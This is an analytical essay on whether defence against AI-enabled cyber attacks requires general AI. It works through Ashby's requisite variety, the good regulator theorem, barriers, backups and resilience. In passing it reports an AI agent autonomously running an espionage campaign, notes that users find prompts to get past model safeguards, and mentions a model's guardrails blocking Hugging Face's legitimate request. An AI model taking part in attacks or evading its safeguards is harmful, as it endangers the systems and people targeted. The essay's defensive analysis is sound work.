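Futurescot reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has set out a plan for "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses in a system and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches as they happen. The plan is still some way from being carried out. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives his reasons for expecting more attacks). So even if defenders need general AI, it may not help them much until they can trust it to act on live systems.

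Nouri (2025) takes the opposite view in *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wants the US government to fund AI built specifically for defence, and writes that "off-the-shelf chatbots won't defend the grid or screen DNA orders". A specialised model would learn normal activity and flag departures from it. Banks already use such models to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri proposes similar systems for the electricity grid and DNA synthesis. On the grid, a model could detect abnormal voltage flows before they damage equipment. For DNA synthesis, it could compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments.

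The DNA example suits Nouri's case well. A screening system needs only two responses, "make it" and "stop", although the number of possible sequences is astronomical. The hard part is telling dangerous orders from harmless ones. One of the main disputes over premise 3 is whether a narrow system can do that for a sequence unlike anything in its training. Nouri's remaining example, tools for detecting AI-generated disinformation, is weaker because, as he admits, they are not keeping up.

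Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also prefers tools, but wants to limit the AI available to attackers as well. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for AI so that nobody builds systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. If the caps worked, attackers would not have the most dangerous kind of general AI. Aguirre expects the remaining AI tools to be "a true source of defense". He objects to the combination of the three properties, so he could accept a defensive system that was broad but closely supervised, which might count as general AI in the sense of premise 3. His proposal depends heavily on international enforcement, whereas Williamson assumes that attackers will ignore any rules.

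### How varied are AI-enabled attacks?

Premise 1 is partly a claim about breadth across domains, and the evidence for that part is good. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence operations, fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse. Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, single out attempts to develop biological weapons and a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine. People tried to do all of this with one company's general models. However, Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, and a disrupted attempt is weak evidence of what would have succeeded.

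This breadth also matters more to a country than to most of the defenders in it. A company with a mail server has to defend against malware and impersonation, but not against pathogens.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on attacks on computers. It studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to classify what each user had asked the models to do. Together, the users' requests covered all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad aims such as getting in or avoiding detection, and 482 of its more specific techniques. The median user sought help with 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

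How far these numbers support premise 1 depends on what one counts. Counted individually, 482 techniques amount to a little under 9 bits. An attacker who picks any 16 of them has about 2 to the power of 98 combinations, or 98 bits, though most would make no sense as an attack. Defenders don't need a separate response to each combination. If stolen passwords stop working, for example, every combination that relies on them fails. The larger number therefore doesn't by itself support the premise.

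The number of techniques that users tried was also only weakly correlated (0.27) with the risk score that Guru and colleagues gave them. The user with the maximum score tried 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users, in an espionage campaign that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack together and decided for itself what to do next.

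All 13,873 recorded actions fitted categories already in the catalogue. That is some evidence against AI producing new kinds of attack, but it is weaker than it looks, because analysts who sort actions into broad existing categories will tend to fit every action into one of them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue has no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack autonomously.

The telecommunications company Verizon, which worked with Anthropic on this data, found that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques (TechTarget). Verizon concluded that attackers were mostly using AI to automate methods that defenders already know how to detect. It added that this assessment might already be out of date, and its data did not cover Mythos (Devdiscourse).

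*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Better basic security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Over the summer, advanced models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

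The pace of attacks has clearly grown. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks from 2025 in which attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI ran some or all of the operation in 79 of the 2026 attacks, compared with 13 the year before. The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from closer attention. The NCSC also finds that the new attack tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

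A regulator can fail because attacks come too fast, even if every attack is familiar. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses the term "temporal variety" for how fast a system can produce responses, and Ashby's general, who couldn't dictate enough orders in a day, didn't have enough of it. This supports a different premise from premise 1, and probably a different conclusion. A defender who faces familiar attacks at a higher rate needs faster responses, and a narrow filter can be very fast.

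The best evidence that AI will also find new ways into systems comes from tests and software patches rather than recorded crimes. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK's AI Security Institute has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC announced the result on 1 December, called it a significant increase in capability, and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. A month earlier, its chief executive had said that large software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

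Vulnerability counts come closer than technique counts to what premise 1 requires, because a patch for one flaw usually doesn't fix the next. If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, defenders will need many more distinct repairs, unless they can remove whole classes of flaws at once.

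## Whether matching variety requires generality

The third premise is that only general AI has enough variety to match attackers who have general AI. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam propose counting attacks separately only when they need different responses. By that count, the number of attacks depends on what the defender can do. A thousand exploits for one flaw in a mail server count as one attack if the administrator can patch the flaw.

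If there is no patch yet, the thousand exploits may count as three disturbances because they need three different responses. The administrator has to cut off outgoing traffic if an exploit copies mail to a stranger, restore from backups if it encrypts the disk, and restart the server if it only causes a crash. The defender's count can also be higher than the attacker's. A thief who steals two passwords with the same trick has done the same thing twice, but if one belongs to an intern and the other to the head of IT, the company needs two different responses.

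In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) describes an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. It has to tell four situations apart and act differently in each, and two new types of screw would raise the number to six. That is right if every type needs its own handling, but if the new screws differ from the old ones only in colour, the robot still has four situations to deal with. Similarly, AI that keeps disguising old exploits in new ways adds little to the variety a defender must match.

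### Variety without generality

A regulator doesn't need to be general to have a response to each disturbance that remains after this sorting, however many there are, because a long enough lookup table will do. For example, an antivirus program could have a list of 1,048,576 file fingerprints, each paired with its own removal instructions. Its variety would be 20 bits, but it could only look up fingerprints. If an attacker changed one byte of a listed file, the fingerprint would no longer match and the program would have no response.

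A table of responses to every possible 1,000-byte message would need 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rows, far too many to store, so a defender has to work out most responses. But this doesn't require general intelligence. A pocket calculator, which can only do arithmetic, can add any two numbers of up to ten digits. That covers 10²⁰ possible inputs (66 bits) and about 20 billion different sums (34 bits).

Generality doesn't guarantee variety. If a company lets a general AI answer only "allow" or "block", the AI has a variety of 1 bit as a regulator, however much it knows.

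### Ten narrow tools

Narrow tools can also combine their variety. Suppose a defender has ten of them, such as a spam filter, a firewall and a program that locks accounts, each with 8 settings. If the tools are independent, they have 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 joint settings, or 30 bits, and an eleventh tool would add 3 more bits. This would refute premise 3 if the premise were only about the number of available responses.

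But 30 bits measures how many positions the tools could be in. To stop an attack, they also have to detect it and move to the right setting in time. If their alarms can distinguish only 16 situations, the tools will use at most 16 of their billion settings, and their usable variety falls from 30 bits to 4. Even if detection were perfect, the law of requisite knowledge would still require somebody to know which setting suits which attack. Each tool can also hold only one setting at a time, which is a problem if two simultaneous attacks need the firewall in different positions. The tools can also fail by acting too late, like Ashby's general with his slow dictation.

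*Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes intrinsic variety from effective variety. Here the 30 bits are the tools' intrinsic variety, and their effective variety is what they will actually do when an attack comes. The paper's simplest example is a heating system that could warm a room in a blizzard if its owner had not set it never to run at full power. Another is the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only in business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. The air force's effective variety at night was zero, although its aircraft gave it intrinsic variety around the clock.

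The distinction also weakens the case for general AI. The commercial model that refused to help Hugging Face presumably had the knowledge to do so, but its guardrails limited its effective variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a similar trade-off, in which rules that keep a subordinate system aligned with its owner's goals usually reduce what it can do. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve every action by its general AI may get less effective variety from it at three in the morning than from a simple filter that the staff trust to act alone.

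Some experimental evidence suggests that defenders can manage with smaller systems. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on security agents and European product rules, reports tests in which a small model that a company could run on its own computers matched a frontier model's results in defence. In one complex scenario, the small model detected the attacker ten times faster. The paper argues for handing more defensive work to such agents, so it is not a neutral source. Even a small language model is also much more general than a spam filter, so the result counts more against the idea that defenders need the largest models than against premise 3. The paper also argues that attack and defence draw on the same capability, and that defences therefore improve as the frontier advances.

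### Small responses and large ones

The multiplication also treats every response as equal in size, so locking one mailbox counts the same as disconnecting a whole company. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) traces this to the information theory that Ashby used, in which any two states are as different as two states can be. The stricter law, which goes back to Bar-Yam's *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004), corrects for this by requiring a match at every scale.

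Suppose a company has ten offices, each with a network link that it can open or close. The links have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint settings, including the one in which all ten are closed. A worm starts spreading from office to office, and the company has to close every link at once to contain it. If each office waits for its own alarm before closing its link, the worm will already be inside. The company has the setting it needs, but offices acting independently have no way to select it together.

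Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam measure how much small-scale variety a system loses when its parts coordinate to act at a larger scale. Suppose two thermostats in two rooms are each on half the time. If they are independent, they have 2 bits of variety at the scale of a single thermostat and none at the scale of the pair. If a wire makes them switch together, they have 1 bit at each scale. The total is 2 bits either way, because in this measure it depends only on the individual parts.

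Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, illustrate this with the human body. Immune cells act locally and largely independently, so they can deal with a great variety of microbes. Muscle fibres pull together, which lets a person dodge a car. No number of immune cells could catch a baseball, and muscles could fight an infection only by destroying healthy tissue too.

This is a warning to anyone who buys ten security products and never connects them. *Polycentric control and requisite variety* (2023) makes a similar point about control systems with several layers, where no layer can handle a complex situation alone and skill depends on how well the layers coordinate. A general AI could coordinate them, but so could something much simpler. According to the 2014 paper, a coarser description of the environment may be enough for large-scale responses. To contain the worm, the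 company needs one switch for all ten links and a rule for when to press it, such as when two offices have raised the alarm.

### A bacterium with two actions

Heylighen and Joslyn's page on Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium, which is about as narrow as a regulator can be. It can increase or decrease its rate of random movement, a variety of 1 bit, yet it finds food and avoids poison in surroundings that contain many kinds of both. It doesn't need a separate response to each poison. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so on average it drifts towards better places.

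The counterexample works, but "two actions" understates what the bacterium does. In 100 successive choices it can produce 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, a variety of 100 bits. It gets to make that many choices because a second of swimming in the wrong direction is rarely fatal, and the next tumble may correct it. If the mistake does kill the cell, the rest of the colony lives on.

A hospital with one set of patient records cannot rely on either advantage. Heylighen and Joslyn write that the blind movements are "normally sufficient", which is a reasonable standard for bacteria but too low for an electricity grid. Poison also doesn't adapt to the bacterium's movements, whereas an intelligent attacker can learn what a defender does and anticipate it. The example therefore doesn't show that two responses would be enough against such an attacker, or against any danger that a defender has to survive on the first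 attempt.

### Does a defender need the attacker's world model?

Another argument for premise 3 concerns knowledge. A general AI can plan attacks because it has a world model, an internal representation of how software, companies and people behave that it can use to predict the results of its actions. On this argument, a defender needs an equally rich model to anticipate those plans, and only general AI has one.

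People who think regulators need models often cite the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Roger Conant worked on information engineering at Ashby's university. Their theorem concerns a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They define regulation as successful when H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes, is as low as possible. They then prove that the simplest regulator to achieve this follows a mapping

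h: S → R

which assigns one action to each state of the system.

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to state s with an action that leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with one that leads to z₂. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes more predictable and lower H(Z), which is impossible because an optimal regulator already minimises H(Z). So all the actions the regulator uses in state s must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore always use just one of them without changing the outcome, which makes its behaviour a mapping from states to actions.

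In Ashby's five-row table, a player can be a model of the disturbances, by Conant and Ashby's definition, while registering only whether the row is 5. Playing γ for rows 1 to 4 and β for row 5 always gives *a*, and the player counts as a model because this strategy is a mapping. A player who tosses a coin between γ and δ in row 1 also gets *a* every time, but isn't following a mapping. Conant and Ashby allow for optimal regulators that are not models, but say they are "all unnecessarily complex". Their paper's title refers to "every good regulator" without this qualification.

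Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, considers the title and summary of the original good regulator paper possibly the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. He objects mainly to the word "model". The proof in effect gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that only copied its input to its output would count as a model of a very complicated system without having reconstructed anything. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise finds the definition so permissive that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models.

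The definition of success also leaves out Ashby's earlier requirement that the steady outcome be a desired one. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing gets the same result every day, so it minimises entropy and counts as good. The unplugged mail server also counts as good by this definition. Another reader replies that "good" here means good at keeping the output regular. That is a fair account of the mathematics, but a defender also needs the mail to be delivered.

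Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, is more sympathetic, and connects the 1970 paper with later work on chaos, information theory and computation. He concludes from twentieth-century mathematics that complex systems are inherently difficult to predict and design. If he is right, a defender whose safety depended on predicting a general AI in detail would struggle even if it had a general AI of its own.

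Several people have tried to prove something closer to the title's claim. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, show that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the regulator. Wentworth proves a stronger result under stricter conditions. His regulator must make the best possible decisions. It receives information in two batches and must store what it needs from the first as compactly as possible until the second arrives. The second batch also determines which problem it has to solve, and the range of problems is wide enough that any difference between the conclusions it could have drawn about the system would matter for at least one problem. What it stores must then be equivalent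 to the probabilities of all the system's states given the first batch, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

A security team that surveys its network in March can't tell which facts will matter in an unknown attack in June, so it has reason to record everything that might. But that record only has to model the company's own network, and a good inventory of machines, software versions and access rights would supply much of it. The team doesn't need to match the attacker's AI on unrelated subjects such as vaccines or election campaigns.

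The closest formal link between generality and world models comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If one offers such an agent a choice between two incompatible goals, its decision reveals which is more likely to succeed. From enough of these choices, one can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

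√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error is at most 0.08 for an even chance (P = 0.5), goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.2. So anyone who knows how the agent behaves can extract a fairly accurate model of its environment, whether or not the designers built one into the agent.

This theorem shows that general agents must have models, but premise 3 needs an argument that good defence requires generality. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. The choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, give no information about these probabilities. A filter that decides whether to deliver a message is close to this case. A team that spends three weeks driving an intruder out of a network is closer to the kind of agent the theorem covers. However, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can fully observe its environment and that the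 environment's rules never change, which does not describe a network with a hidden intruder.

"World model" is a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply it to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Most defenders need a model for a narrow purpose, and the same paper says that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

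### Attacks that nobody listed

The best reply in favor of general AI is that nobody can list all the attacks in advance. The lookup table has no row for a new kind of attack, and the ten tools may have a joint setting among their billion that would stop it but no alarm to trigger that setting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that designers may not fully know the variety a system will face, and that a system prepared only for a limited range of scenarios can fail when something unexpected happens. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar case about the safeguards developers put on AI models to prevent misuse. Most of these are preset rules based on assumptions about what attackers can do, and those assumptions become less reliable as AI agents improve.

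A general AI might use knowledge from other fields to recognise an unfamiliar attack. It might also create a new response, for example by writing a patch during the attack. In Ashby's terms, the patch adds a column to the table. Gershenson's robot can't add a response when a fifth type of screw arrives, whereas a human worker would look for another screwdriver.

Conant and Ashby's paper also suggests that narrow defenders can respond to errors without knowing what caused them. It distinguishes regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from regulators that respond to the error it produces. A cow has both kinds. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. Usually, though, its skin senses cold air first, and its body starts to warm itself before the blood cools. The brain centre is a reserve that works without information about why the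 blood is cold.

An error-controlled defence for a mail server would monitor the essential variables without trying to identify the attack. If mail slowed down or an unknown account gained administrator rights, it would isolate the server and restore a clean copy. This can work against attacks nobody has listed, as long as the damage shows up in something the defence monitors and restoring the copy undoes it. As with the thermostat, a little of the disturbance gets through first, which is why Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior. For a server, that might mean an hour of delayed mail. But restoring a backup can't undo the theft of a patient's records or stop a pathogen that has started to spread.

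The case for general AI is therefore strongest where an attack is of a new kind and the first damage is permanent, because the defender has to recognise the threat beforehand without an earlier example to compare it with. Narrow tools that separately check a purchase of laboratory equipment, a forged permit and a job application might flag none of them, while a system competent in all three areas might connect them and detect the threat. Human specialists could make the same connection if they compared notes, though perhaps not in time.

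## How a defence can need less variety

A tortoise's shell protects it even if the tortoise doesn't notice the attack, whereas a spam filter or a general AI has to detect an attack before it can respond. Ashby describes the shell as a "simple passive block", which reduces all sorts of impacts, blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. He puts tree bark, the seal's blubber and the human skull in the same class. At the other extreme, a fencer fighting a deadly duel without armour has to watch the opponent closely, anticipate each attack and meet it with a defence that is just as complex and mobile. If the parries succeed, the fencer's blood volume stays within normal limits, much as if there had been no duel.

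Ashby devotes the rest of his book to the fencer's type of defence, which he calls active. This bears on premise 4, the claim that nothing else lowers the variety a defender has to match. His no-repeat condition excludes tables that make R's game "too easy to be of interest". A tortoise's table is full of repeats, so the plain law describes only a defender without armour and can't show that armour doesn't work.

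*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* leaves k out of the law and says that any disturbance entropy beyond the capacity of the regulator's channel "is necessarily reflected in the output". That is true of the fencer but not of the tortoise. Elsewhere the paper does allow for the tortoise, saying that disturbances pile up without feedback "unless the plant is intrinsically stable" (the "plant" is the system being controlled). On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn give a general reason why armour is possible: some changes run in only one direction, so variety can also fall by itself. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom without anyone having to know where it started.

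### Barriers, constraints and wider limits

A fixed barrier gives the same safe outcome for many attacks without detecting them or changing its response. In the extended law, the barrier raises k, the number of attacks that can lead to the same outcome under the same response. For example, if a mail server's system disk is read-only, no program can install itself there, whatever it was written to do.

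A constraint on disturbances lowers V_D, the variety of the attacks. Ashby is mostly interested in constraints that a regulator discovers. The first estimate of V_D may be too high because it treats things as independent when they aren't, and he writes that finding the constraint may turn "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible". The constraint he studies most closely is repetition. The cough reflex removes dust throughout a lifetime, and a lifeboat goes out to one wreck after another, so a response that works once remains useful. He gives one possible exception, an observatory preparing for a supernova that its director is unlikely to see twice. A defender can also impose a constraint. Each part of a system that is exposed to the world adds to the variety of the disturbances, so a company that shuts down its webmail page no longer has to deal with attacks on that page.

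Backups, recovery plans and spare capacity can all widen the acceptable set, which raises m, the number of outcomes that count as survival. A hospital with its own generator can carry on through a power cut that would otherwise have closed its operating theatres.

A firewall can be either a barrier or a constraint, depending on what D includes. If D includes everything that strangers send to the company, the firewall is a barrier. It belongs to the table, T, and gives one outcome, "dropped", for thousands of different connections. If D includes only what reaches the server, the firewall is a constraint, because it has already removed those connections from D. Ashby accepts both descriptions, because in a large system one can often draw the boundary between D and T in several equally satisfactory ways. But a defender who switches between them partway through a calculation will count the firewall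 twice.

When Ashby lists what a small regulator can do about a very large system, he mentions lowering standards, enlarging the regulator and finding constraints, but not barriers. He says that constraints are "the only way" if the regulator's capacity is fixed. Leaving out barriers makes sense for a biologist, who has to take T as "the hard external world", but the designer of a server can change T.

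### 4,096 attacks and 16 responses

Suppose a mail server faces 4,096 kinds of attack (12 bits) and its defender has 16 responses (4 bits). If a given response never produces the same outcome against two different attacks, Ashby's law implies that there will be at least 4,096/16 = 256 different outcomes (8 bits). If only one of them is acceptable, the defender can achieve it against at most 16 of the attacks.

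Now suppose the attacks belong to 16 families of 256, one for each way into the server. Engineers rebuild the server so that all the attacks in a family have the same effect under any given response. This barrier raises k to 256, or 8 bits, and the minimum variety of outcomes becomes

12 − 8 − 4 = 0 bits

which is a single outcome. The defender can achieve it with one suitable response for each family. If four outcomes are acceptable instead of one (say, mail that arrives on time, an hour late, four hours late or without its attachments), the defender saves another 2 bits. At best, 4 responses are then enough instead of 16.

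A constraint could help too. If each attack combines one of the 16 ways in with one of 16 tools and one of 16 aims, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. If the defender discovers that each way in works with only one tool, just 256 combinations can occur, and V_D falls from 12 bits to 8. The defender still needs 16 responses, though, because the constraint has removed only attacks that the barrier already made equivalent to others. Each family now has 16 members, so k falls from 256 to 16, and subtracting the barrier's original 8 bits from the new V_D would wrongly suggest that a single response is enough.

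| Defence | Kinds of attack | k | Acceptable outcomes | Responses needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Barrier | 4,096 | 256 | 1 | 16 |
| Barrier and wider acceptable set | 4,096 | 256 | 4 | 4 |
| Constraint | 256 | 1 | 1 | 256 |
| Constraint and barrier | 256 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

These are minimums, and k can make a barrier look better than it is, because k is only the largest number of attacks that share an outcome and doesn't show how many attacks the barrier misses. Suppose the server blocks one family of 256 attacks and does nothing about the other 3,840. Then k is still 256, and the formula allows a single outcome. But if no two of those 3,840 attacks lead to the same outcome under the same response, 16 responses can't reduce them to fewer than 240 outcomes.

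The shared outcome also has to be safe. A lock so worn that any key opens it gives the same outcome for every key, and thousands of exploits that use the same flaw to take control of a server also share one outcome. A defender can exclude such cases by listing, for each response, the attacks against which it gives an acceptable outcome. If the longest list has s attacks, the defender needs at least 4,096/s responses, and every attack has to be on at least one list. For the worn lock, k is very large but s is zero. If one response has all 4,096 attacks on its list, the defender can use it permanently and needs no variety, like the tortoise.

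### What a defender gains by looking

The rule that each bit of information a controller gathers is worth at most one extra bit of regulation comes from Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. They proved it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). A system starts in an uncertain state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system ends in state X′. The controller either looks at X first (closed-loop control) or acts without looking, like a hand brake (open-loop control). If ΔH is the fall in entropy from X to X′, then

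ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C)

The first term on the right is the largest fall that any one fixed action can produce, from any starting distribution. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much information the controller has about the state.

The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Once the controller has looked and chosen an action c, it is applying a fixed action to whichever states are still possible, so

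H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open^max

The same holds on average over all actions, so H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max. Knowing the controller's action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining these inequalities and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a bit that is either 0 or 1, like a switch that is either down or up. The controller can leave the switch alone or flip it. If it can't see the switch, neither action reduces the uncertainty about the switch's position. If it looks first, it gains 1 bit of information and can flip the switch only when it is down, so the switch always ends in the up position. A third action, pushing the switch up from either position, would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without requiring any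 information. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative, because the lost entropy has to reappear in the controller or its surroundings. For example, the blows that a tortoise survives leave scratches and a little heat in its shell.

The theorem measures both barriers and active defence in bits. In the mail-server example, suppose all 4,096 attacks are equally likely. A fixed response on the rebuilt server can remove at most 8 of the 12 bits, so the defender has to gather at least 4 bits about each attack to hold the server to one outcome. Four bits are enough to identify the family, and the defender has no use for the other 8, which would identify the attack within the family. The barrier therefore reduces the work of detection as well as the number of responses. This weakens what looked like the best argument for general AI, that it could recognise attacks nobody has listed. The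 defender doesn't need to recognise a new variant within an old family, but would still need to recognise a seventeenth family.

Touchette and Lloyd also prove that a controller that makes no observations can never do better by choosing its action at random than by always using the best one. A shell therefore loses nothing by staying the same, as long as the disturbances don't depend on the shell. Their proof assumes this independence, so it doesn't count against the constantly changing systems that Adams and colleagues recommend against attackers who study their target.

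The first term in the theorem can overstate what a barrier achieves, for much the same reason as k does. A server that blocks only one family of attacks removes 8 bits if attackers use only that family, but half a bit if they use all 4,096 attacks equally often. The theorem uses the 8-bit figure in both cases, so it may greatly understate how much the defender needs to know. Entropy also doesn't measure safety, so unplugging the server would count as removing all 12 bits.

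The limit of one bit of improvement for each bit of information also depends on measuring success by entropy. Wentworth, in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, imagines a channel that can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who guesses will get about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who knows the password will get all million through, so 50 bits of information bring a gain of almost a million. The same may be true of a defender whose success depends on one crucial fact. Learning that an intruder has an administrator's password takes very little information, but it might save the company. This is a point in favour of active defence, which we would undervalue if we relied on the theorem alone.

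### Surviving more outcomes

Ashby calls redefining what is acceptable, or lowering one's standards, a "somewhat trivial solution". For example, a hospital could satisfy the formula by treating the loss of patients' records as acceptable, but this wouldn't help the patients.

A backup is more useful because it lets more courses of events meet the hospital's standard, which is still that its records should be intact by the end of the week. Ashby allows an outcome to be a whole course of events, as when a thirsty animal follows one path and finds relief or follows another and dies. If malware encrypts the hospital's records on Monday and there is no backup, the records are lost. With a backup, staff work on paper until Wednesday and then have the records again.

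Somebody still has to notice the damage and restore the copy, so this isn't a pure barrier. A greater weakness is that an outcome may be acceptable once but not repeatedly. A hospital that can manage working on paper for two days once a year might have to close if it had to do so every month. Its acceptable set should therefore describe what it can survive over a year as well as in a single attack.

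People who work on AI policy apply the same idea to whole societies and call it resilience. The Marconi Society's *The Future of Resilience in the Age of AI* describes eliminating all failures as unrealistic and calls for systems that can absorb disruption and recover quickly. It also calls for those systems to be robust and closely monitored, so its version of resilience includes barriers and active defence.

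*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts adaptation with the more common approach of finding harmful capabilities in AI systems and changing how developers build or release those systems. Developers might block harmful prompts, or governments might regulate deployment. In Ashby's terms, that approach is a constraint on disturbances. If no available model will help with an attack, attackers who need that help can't carry it out. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives several reasons why such constraints are unreliable. Safeguards are not mandatory, and some developers leave them out to preserve the quality of their models. People can remove other developers' safeguards cheaply, especially from models whose weights anyone can download. Users have also found prompts that get past the safeguards on closed models, and someone could steal those models' weights.

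Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, governments can't rely on keeping V_D low. They favour a broad portfolio of defences, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one part, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". Their essay sets out the outlook and plans of a new research organisation, so it offers a position more than evidence that resilience works. But the position fits the law well. A wider acceptable set helps most when nobody can predict the attacks, because its benefit doesn't depend on how the damage was caused. A city with a reserve water supply can cope with losing its main pumping station to either malware or an earthquake. A wider acceptable set doesn't help with a loss that the city can't recover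 from.

### What a barrier costs its users

Barriers can also get in the way of legitimate use. A ban on spreadsheets blocks harmless ones as well as an attacker's. Ashby's scheme can account for this problem because he adds a controller, C, who decides what the outcome should be. For the mail server, C would be the staff, who want to send and receive whatever they choose. An ideal defence blocks everything from D without blocking anything from C.

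In one of Ashby's exercises, C has to transmit 20 bits a second while D adds noise at 5 bits a second. With the regulator held constant, the outcome varies at only 2 bits a second, so T already absorbs 3 bits a second of the noise. The regulator therefore has to take in at least 2 bits a second from D and 20 from C, and send on 22. If T absorbed nothing, the regulator would have to take in 5 bits a second from D and send on 25. In this exercise T blocks noise without blocking any of C's signal, but a real barrier may block both.

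One can measure the burden on users as the variety they lose. If a hospital's staff can exchange 1,024 types of file (10 bits) and a new rule allows only 64 (6 bits), they lose 4 bits. But if the banned types made up just 1% of the files that people sent, the loss measured as entropy is less than 0.2 bits per file. Neither figure is enough to judge the rule, because the banned 1% could be obsolete formats that nobody would miss or scans that surgeons need before an operation. Subtracting the users' lost bits from the attackers' would also be a mistake, because the two aren't worth the same. If the hospital makes an exception for the scans, staff can use them again, but so can attackers who are able to hide attacks in them.

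A barrier hinders users least when it blocks something that only attackers need. Hardly anyone needs a stranger's email to be able to run commands on a server, so blocking that barely affects staff. Barriers hinder users most when attackers need the same thing they do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that the ability to detect vulnerabilities helps both attackers and security companies, which makes it hard to restrict one use without harming the other. Hugging Face ran into this sort of problem when guardrails blocked its request for help.

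If attackers and legitimate users make identical requests, a barrier has to distinguish between the people making them. Wentworth's password does this efficiently. It rejects all but one of 2⁵⁰ possible guesses, while a legitimate user enters 50 bits and can then send a million. The barrier still needs no information about which attack is coming, but the password has to stay secret.

A barrier can also deprive the defender of information. The higher animals have sensitive skins and an instinct for play and curiosity, which bring in more variety than they immediately need. Ashby's explanation is that some of this variety is information, which the regulator can use to block the rest. A server that silently discards every suspicious message protects its users but doesn't warn the administrators when someone starts to probe it. Logging the rejected messages would restore much of that warning,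 provided that attackers can't use the log to attack the program that reads it.

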